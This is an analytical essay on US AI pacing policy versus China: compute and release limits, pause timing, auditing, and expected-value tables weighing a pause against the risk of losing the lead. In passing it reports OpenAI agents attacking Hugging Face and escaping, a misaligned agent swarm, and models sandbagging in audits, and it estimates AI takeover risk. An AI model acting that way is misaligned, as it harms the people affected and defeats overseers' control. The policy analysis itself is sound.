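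A direct comparison of the two sides' compute looks worse for the United States. If a top American lab has sixteen times the compute of a top Chinese one but can use only 5% of it for capability work, that share equals 0.8 times the Chinese lab's total compute. But the Chinese lab also needs compute to serve its customers. Nick Corvino's estimates for ChinaTalk imply that about 23% of the Chinese chips in use at any moment are training models. The table shows the American advantage in compute for capability work, depending on the share of compute each side uses for it.

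| American share for capability work | Chinese lab uses 100% | Chinese lab uses 50% | Chinese lab uses 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 35 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.6 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 5% | 0.8 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |

Corvino's share is based on a single training run, and a lab with few customers could have a much higher share. Chinese labs could also respond to an American limit by turning customers away, which would move them towards the first column.

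China could go further and pool its chips. In an older forecast, the AI Futures Project imagined a Chinese national project with 10% of the world's AI compute, against 15 to 20% for the leading American company. If that company could use only 5% of its chips for capability work, it would have at most 1% of the world's compute for that work, a tenth of the Chinese project's total. China is further from this than the forecast assumed, since Epoch AI counts only 5 to 10% of the world's compute in the whole country.

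ChinaTalk expects limits on inputs to erase "a chunk of the US lead" but thinks the United States would probably keep the rest. That is plausible if inputs are cut by half or even three-quarters. Cutting them to 5% would set the United States back by more than its present lead, unless Chinese labs also slowed a great deal because they lacked American models to copy.

Other policies could offset part of the lead lost to a slowdown. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that the November rule on renting chips abroad would add six months to the US lead if the Commerce Department enforces it. At 3.25 months per doubling of compute, six months would offset a cut of a little over 70% in American research compute. Enforcement is uncertain, though, and the six-month estimate uses the same conversion of compute into months, so any error in the rate would affect both the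 lead gained from the rule and the lead lost to the cut.

Companies could also get around a limit. For example, the AI Futures Project describes a company selling compute to an outside firm, which uses it to generate training data and sells the data back. The compute would officially count as sold to a customer. The project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' conversations. Evasion would preserve more of the lead but reduce the safety benefit.

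### Older models for AI research

A different proposal from the AI Futures Project limits how companies automate their own research but does not restrict compute. For that work, they could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. People would still do research at full speed, and companies could sell their newest models to the public.

The rule would reduce the lead by a fairly small amount today. At 15 points a year on Epoch's index, nine months of progress is about 11 points. If each point makes researchers 2 to 4% more productive, as METR's survey of technical workers suggests, the rule would make them 20 to 35% less productive than they would be with the newest models. Better methods account for about half of capability growth, so American progress would slow by 10 to 18%, a loss of one to two months a year. If each point raised productivity by 9%, the highest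 of the earlier estimates, the loss would be nearly four months.

The nine-month rule would give up more of the lead as AI systems took over more of the work. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage, because the rule would slow progress most when progress was most dangerous. By contrast, a fixed limit on compute gains most of its extra time at lower levels of capability. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development may also find the nine-month rule easier to accept, because they would expect it to give up very little of the lead.

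The rule would give Chinese labs an advantage. A company would release a new model to the public before its own researchers could use it to build the next one, and Chinese researchers already use American models. A lab in Beijing could therefore use the newest Claude for AI research months before Anthropic could. American companies would have to block that access for the rule to work as intended, and many Chinese users already get around such blocks through resellers.

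### Longer testing before release

Longer testing before release would not slow progress inside the companies, but it would give Chinese labs older models to copy. ChinaTalk gives an example in which following American labs is worth about six months to China. If American labs then delayed releases by six more months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of fresh models, and the balance might not change much. ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it.

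The true lead here is the gap between the best American model, released or not, and the best Chinese one. The visible lead counts only the American models the public can use. Gan's model shows how a delay would affect each. Suppose American companies have been releasing models as soon as they are ready but now add six months of testing, and Chinese labs can copy only released models. The other inputs are the same as before.

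| Months since the rule began | True lead | Visible lead | True lead if China copies nothing | Visible lead if China copies nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 8.2 | 2.2 | 7 | 1 |
| 12 | 9.9 | 3.9 | 7 | 1 |
| 24 | 11.8 | 5.8 | 7 | 1 |

The true lead never shrinks in this calculation, even if Chinese labs copy nothing. But after six months of the rule, China would seem from public rankings to have almost caught up, and a government that relied on those rankings might drop the rule just as it was starting to work.

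An anonymous source blamed the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 partly on defences against distillation. This offers some support for the idea that Chinese labs slow down when they have less to copy. But in the meantime Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model about a quarter of GLM-5.5's planned size, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

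Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the loss of distillation to affect the smaller updates between major releases first (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Those updates depend mostly on post-training, where copied answers help most. Limits on compute would do more harm to the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. A release delay, like defences against distillation, would probably slow Chinese updates within months but have little effect on the large runs.

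American companies would earn less from a new model if they had to wait six more months to sell it. ChinaTalk accepts this but notes that the lost revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese labs. Some of it probably would, because customers can buy only what companies have released. If released American models were only two months ahead, a cheaper Chinese model would look much more attractive than it does now.

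Theft is a more serious problem, because a spy could take a model six months ahead of anything Chinese labs could buy access to, which would undo the whole benefit of the delay.

Delaying releases would also do little about the dangers inside the labs. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on unreleased models, so a longer wait before release would not have stopped them. A delay would widen the gap between a company's internal and public models, and the Institute for Progress warns that a growing gap could concentrate power in that company.

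### Limits that start when danger appears

The designs so far would slow AI development from the first day. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment prefers to be able to adjust the speed as conditions change. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he considers it a blunder to halt and then restart from a worse position. He divides the options into input limits, safety gates that a company must pass before it continues, and speed limits on how much progress it may make at a time. He would use all three in sequence. Input limits are popular because governments can easily measure them and companies can easily agree to them, but he thinks companies could game them fairly easily.

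Leicht thinks the American lead over China is now large enough for Congress and the White House to restrict AI development without a deal. If they have no good design ready, he expects them to choose a crude one, such as shutting down a lab or ordering companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Qian is less optimistic. She argues that fear of losing to China has little to do with the measured gap, so a larger lead might not make Washington any more willing to slow down.

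The Institute for Progress proposes that the government decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and how much of each is too much. A company that crossed one of these thresholds would have an incentive to move chips and staff from that work to customers, new applications or safety. The plan would not reduce the lead until a company crossed a threshold, and even then progress could be much faster than today's. One of the institute's criteria is that a policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. It therefore wants Washington to extend the lead first, with tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and to prepare joint guidelines with Beijing.

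Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought has also laid out how the United States might pace AI. But according to ChinaTalk, nobody had yet combined such plans with estimates of how much China depends on American models.

The AI Futures Project prefers a limit on risk that takes China into account. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to catastrophe, and the government would set the limit no lower than the United States could reach on its own without falling behind. The size of the US lead would therefore restrict how much safer a domestic slowdown could make AI. In the project's example, going from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top human experts takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The limit reduces that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead. With three leading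 companies, each could then run a risk of roughly 1% a month. These numbers are only illustrations, and the project describes a limit of 1% a month as enormously high.

A partial slowdown would give up the least lead if AI was already accelerating its own development. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little, according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*. He was describing an international agreement, but the argument can also hold for one country. Suppose automated research would let American labs advance at three times today's pace, but a rule limited them to 1.5 times while China continued at today's pace. The American lead would still grow by half a month every month. The argument fails if Chinese labs can also automate their research, or steal the models that do it.

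### Speeding up again

Speeding up again when China gets close works better after a slowdown than after a halt. A company that has stopped training needs about three months to produce a better model, while one that has only slowed down still has training runs in progress. The slowed company's staff are still working, its security systems are still running, and it can move chips back to research as fast as it can take them from customers.

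The government must know how large the lead is before it can use this option. Benchmarks cover only public models, and in January the Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie said the gap might be widening because American companies had many unreleased models, according to eWeek. A release delay would make public comparisons even less useful. The government would need auditors to test American models inside the companies and to watch for models that underperform on purpose. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this, for example by giving a model extra training on research tasks to see whether its scores jump.

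In November, OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pre-trained models had changed over time and suggested using this simpler measure for pacing, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. It doesn't capture gains from post-training, which now takes most of the compute, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models improved quickly in other ways. Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make any exact limit on capability hard to enforce.

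China's progress is harder to see. Moonshot released its last three major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so public releases would show Washington where one leading lab stands only about every six months. The Institute for Progress wants intelligence agencies to collect more on foreign AI development and find ways to monitor compute without the other country's cooperation. It also wants the Commerce Department to track where American chips go.

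The November rule should help with this. Data centres abroad must now answer questions about who their customers are, and exporters must report monthly on exempt shipments to American buyers in the five countries where other buyers need a licence. Washington would learn how much compute Chinese companies rent, but not how they use the chips in China, where a national project would probably run.

Poor measurement makes it hard to choose when to speed up. The estimated gap for Kimi K3 could have been wrong by about two months in either direction. Suppose American labs move at half speed and the government plans to lift the limit when the lead falls to three months. With an error of that size, the measured lead could reach three months as early as month five, when the true lead is five months, or as late as month 32, when it is one month. The US government has not settled on a target lead either.

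Congress would also have to authorize an agency in advance to relax the rule, because passing a bill can take longer than building a new generation of models. Companies would press the agency to use that power early, and they could often cite the visible lead as a reason.

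## Is it the lead or the level of capability that makes a pause worth having?

A government that plans to speed up again when China gets close is judging its pause by whether the United States is still ahead when it ends. Other people judge a pause by how capable AI becomes before anyone knows how to make it safe. For them, a pause is worth having if it prevents a system that people cannot control, whoever would have built it. If two years of delay taught researchers to control much more capable AI but left China half a year ahead, the pause would be worth having for safety but not for keeping the lead.

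### The case for staying ahead

American officials mostly assert the lead standard without arguing for it. Brookings' June 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race* played two examples. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was trailing substantially and that "we want to make sure that we keep that lead". Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". David Sacks, like Trump and Johnson, treats the contest as one the United States could lose.

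Anthropic argues in its May policy paper that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove that limit. It also argues that a government could deploy a new military capability, such as autonomous targeting, within weeks of a model acquiring it. It adds that if a Chinese lab had built Claude Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have had first use of a system that finds and combines software flaws by itself.

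Anthropic also argues that a close race makes everyone less careful, because companies rush their releases and governments hesitate to regulate. In *The free world must prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner likewise considers a tight race the most dangerous situation. This argument should appeal to people who care only about safety, but it works only if the leader uses its lead to slow down.

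Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a small advantage in frontier models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, points out that a government can repress its own people without threatening other countries. That objection is weak for hacking, since Anthropic says the Chinese government already uses AI to break into foreign companies and agencies, but it is stronger against the idea that a lead of a few months would change the balance of power.

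Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, describes something close to a finish line for AI, although Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests one. If American models became superintelligent, far beyond human ability, while Chinese models were still approaching that point, China's strength in robots and drones would count for much less. The same would be true with the countries reversed. Losing the lead at today's level of capability might do little harm and be reversible, while losing it near that threshold might be permanent.

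### The case for slowing whoever builds first

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, sets out the safety standard in the tenth essay of a series on aligning AI, or making it reliably act as people intend. Making each generation of AI safe takes time, and developers who build the next one too soon may destroy or disempower humanity. Carlsmith argues that anyone who accepts that such scenarios are realistic but rejects any restraint is in effect saying that, in those scenarios, "our plan is to die".

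Amodei's fear of losing control of AI doesn't depend on which country builds it. In his September essay, he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as badly aligned as the July swarm from an American company, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The safety standard also allows much more risk than aviation rules do. The AI Futures Project contrasts its illustrative limit, a 1% chance of irreversible AI takeover per month, with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour, or less than one in a million over a month of continuous flying.

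Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much time safety requires. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Eli Lifland, writing for the project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

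Carlsmith thinks a delay is justified only if it reduces the risk from AI by enough to outweigh the risks of waiting. During a delay, humanity still faces nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which safe superintelligence might help to prevent. He puts the chance of such a catastrophe at roughly 0.1% a year, and an average person's chance of dying at about 0.75% a year. On those numbers, further delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks that would be easy for several years, though perhaps not for decades. Because waiting is also risky, he thinks it could be a mistake to demand something like a formal proof of safety before restarting.

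These numbers leave out competition with other countries. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a country or company can hold back. It can "burn a lead", slowing down only while it stays ahead, or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. Burning a lead satisfies the lead standard. A country or company might drop out because it refuses to cause a catastrophe itself, even if a rival then causes one, or because it hopes to reduce the pressure on others to race. It could still publish safety research after dropping out, but the countries still racing would pose the same danger as before.

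### What the United States would need to be ahead in

Some people think both sides focus too much on the best model. Heim cares more about how many AI "workers" a country's compute can support, and adds that ample compute also lets the country export AI services and chips, which brings influence abroad.

Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, applies similar reasoning to a slowdown in which companies limit frontier research but keep selling their models. Parrack concludes that the United States could accept such a slowdown because its real advantage is its nine-to-one lead in compute, not its few months' lead in research. If China put half its compute into research, the United States could match that amount and still have 17 times as much compute as China for running models.

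Parrack also estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The American lab could then use less than 30% of its compute and still match a Chinese lab that used all of its own for research. At the sixteen-fold ratio that the Institute for Progress uses, it would need about 6%. Extra compute doesn't help a lab that has stopped research altogether, so this supports a slowdown more than a halt.

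A slowdown might also delay progress less than it appears to. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and that the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might have prevented some of these setbacks. But OpenAI's pauses were short, so avoiding them would not make up for a long slowdown.

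Having nine times as much compute as China would help the United States less if China had better models. Parrack suggests that the United States could field several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker, but this assumes that the two countries' models are roughly equal. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack in the Chrome browser test, and running more copies of it would probably not have helped.

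A country with more compute also won't necessarily use it well. Alexander thinks China's plan is to accept models one or two years behind America's and put them to work faster in factories, drones and missile targeting. Anthropic considers model capability the most important part of the competition, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

If use across the economy matters most, a pause on training would do little damage and might even help, because AI companies would have more chips for serving customers. Alexander thinks rules on those customers could harm America's position more than the safety rules now under discussion. His example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess it for discrimination every year. Small organisations might respond to such a law by giving up on AI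 entirely.

### How large a lead would be enough

People in Washington told Qian that tighter export controls and action against distillation would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. None of them could tell her how large a lead would be enough. She concludes from the policies they support that their answer is "the larger, the better".

Qian thinks the missing number reflects anxiety more than a gap in the evidence. China's electricity, data, talent and open models each make it seem about to win, even when it is months behind on benchmarks. She argues that many of these impressions come from mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements, or resources for usable capabilities. If nobody deals with the anxiety, she expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

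Amodei would reply that a larger lead gives democracies more "breathing room", which is true but incomplete. In the simple model of a pause, the lead a country needs is the length of the pause multiplied by the holdout's catch-up speed, expressed as a fraction of the American pace before the pause. The table shows the lead at which the two countries would finish level.

| Length of pause | Lead needed if China catches up at 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 1 |
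|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 4.2 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 8.4 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months |
| 60 months | 30 months | 42 months | 60 months |

The present lead of about seven months, or nine with unreleased models, is therefore close to enough for Amodei's extra year. A two-year pause would need the lead that Anthropic hopes stricter policy could secure, and Lifland's many years would need a lead that nobody expects. Anyone who first decides how long the pause must last can answer Qian's question, but people who fear China may still raise the target each time it is met.

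How a country gets its lead also matters. Limits on chips and distillation slow the rival without bringing dangerous AI closer. Faster American development brings it closer and may not widen the lead. The gap on Epoch's index was still about seven months at the end of 2026, after three years of American companies racing as hard as they could.

### Putting numbers on the choice

The two standards can be combined in one calculation, using the AI Futures Project's illustrative risks. Suppose racing ahead carries a 75% risk of catastrophe and a pause reduces this to 40%. A future in which the United States leads and there is no catastrophe has a value of 1, and a catastrophe has a value of 0. If China leads and there is no catastrophe, a share d of the value is lost. Let q be the chance that the United States loses its lead because of the pause.

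Racing is then worth 0.25, assuming it keeps the lead. Pausing is worth 0.6 × (1 − q × d), where q is the chance that pausing loses the lead and d is the share of the future's value that a Chinese lead would destroy. Pausing is better unless q × d exceeds about 0.58 (1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.6). Someone who thought a Chinese lead would destroy half the value of the future should therefore choose the pause even if it were certain to lose the lead, because q × d would be only 0.5.

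Now suppose the risks are 5% with racing and 3% with a pause. The limit falls to 1 − 0.95 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.02, so the same person should accept no more than a 4% chance of losing the lead. A one-year pause that cut risk by two percentage points would easily pass Carlsmith's test for whether a delay is worthwhile, so the danger of losing the lead would be the only reason not to pause.

These calculations help explain why people who agree about China can disagree about a pause. A six-month pause might well carry more than a 4% chance of losing the lead, since a fast holdout would catch up in four months. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe and a Chinese lead would be disastrous can therefore reasonably oppose even a short pause.

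The AI Futures Project meant its 40% to describe a slowdown that keeps the United States ahead, so a pause that lost the lead might not reduce the risk that far. But racing can lose the lead too, for example if China steals the best American model. If racing carried a 10% chance of losing the lead, the person in the low-risk case could accept up to a 14% chance of losing it through a pause.

### If the holdout's own system causes the catastrophe

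The calculation so far assumes that the risk stays at the lower, paused level even if China builds the most advanced AI first. This favors the pause, because China may be no more careful after taking the lead than a racing United States would be. If r is the risk of catastrophe when China builds first, the pause is worth (1 − q) × 0.6 + q × (1 − r) × (1 − d) in the high-risk case. The table shows the highest chance of losing the lead at which a pause is still better than racing.

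| Risk with racing and with a pause | Value lost if China leads (d) | China as safe as a paused US | China as risky as a racing US | China riskier still (r = 90% or 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 40% | 10% | any | 93% | 69% |
| 75% and 40% | 50% | any | 74% | 64% |
| 75% and 40% | 100% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| 5% and 3% | 10% | 21% | 17% | 13% |
| 5% and 3% | 50% | 4.1% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| 5% and 3% | 100% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

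A careless holdout matters most when the risks are high and a Chinese lead would otherwise not be very bad. In the top two rows, the pause is no longer better regardless of how likely it is to lose the lead, because a pause that was certain to let an equally reckless rival build first would only change who ran the 75% risk. People who fear loss of control therefore have a reason to care about the lead even if they do not mind which government holds it.

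There is some evidence that r would be higher in China. Anthropic reports that, as of last year, only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. In CAISI's tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But these figures concern openness and misuse, and do not show whether a Chinese lab would be more likely to lose control of its systems. The best-known case of agents escaping happened at OpenAI.

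The table also assumes that only the first country to build advanced AI can cause the catastrophe. This would be true if the leader could use its AI to stop the other country's AI or protect against it. Otherwise, a second country building it would add to the danger. In Carlsmith's example, superintelligence carries a 50% risk of extinction if one's own country builds it and 60% if the rival does. If both built it and the two risks were independent, humanity would have a 20% chance of surviving (0.5 × 0.4). If one's own country dropped out, the chance would be 40%, so dropping out would be safer even though the rival would then be sure to lead.

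### What would change someone's mind

People who hold either standard can support a pause no longer than the lead. They can also support better security against theft, which protects the lead and keeps dangerous models out of careless hands. The two standards conflict when making AI safe takes longer than the lead allows, or when the only way to widen the lead is to build more capable AI sooner.

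Someone who judges by the lead should move towards the safety standard if the risk from racing turns out to be high and extra time clearly reduces it. Amodei still rejects a full halt because he thinks AI can be built safely. But he added in his second essay, as Lifland quotes it, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". More escapes by AI agents, despite the safeguards companies added this autumn, would be evidence for such a change of view.

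If researchers learned nothing from a pause, the risk would be the same afterwards and losing any of the lead would bring no benefit. In that case, someone who judges by safety should care more about the lead. Amodei thinks researchers would have learned little from a pause in 2023, because models were too weak to be of much use for studying how to control capable ones. He now calls the current models an almost endless gold mine for such research. The AI Futures Project agrees that time is more valuable later, but warns that a government that waits for the most dangerous moment might never act. Its members disagree on whether slowing aggressively today would be clearly good or roughly neutral.

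The value of d also depends on how Americans expect to use their own lead. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Sam Altman sees two major risks, loss of control and too much power in the hands of one person or company. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh everything else. If an American lead could itself end in a dangerous concentration of power, losing it would do less harm than the official statements imply. Carlsmith takes the opposite risk seriously too, and thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too slow to admit that restraint might help authoritarian states gain lasting power.

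China's willingness to stop might change more minds than any of these. Carlsmith thinks the contest, which commentators often call a prisoner's dilemma, may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if only one's own country rushes, but 10% if neither does. Suppose a future without extinction is worth 1 if one's own country leads, v if the rival does, and halfway between if neither rushes. If the rival waits, waiting too is worth 0.9 × (1 + v) ÷ 2. This is more than the 0.5 from rushing unless v is below about 0.11, which would mean that a future led by the rival was almost worthless.

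In this example, the best reply to a rival that rushes is to rush too, so a country that assumes the other will defect can cause it to do so. Carlsmith admits that the real situation could be worse than a stag hunt, since a government that does not believe in the danger would rush whatever others did. Lifland's plan would test whether China would do that. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and Beijing was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. In the middle case, every three months of such a pause would shorten the lead by about two months.
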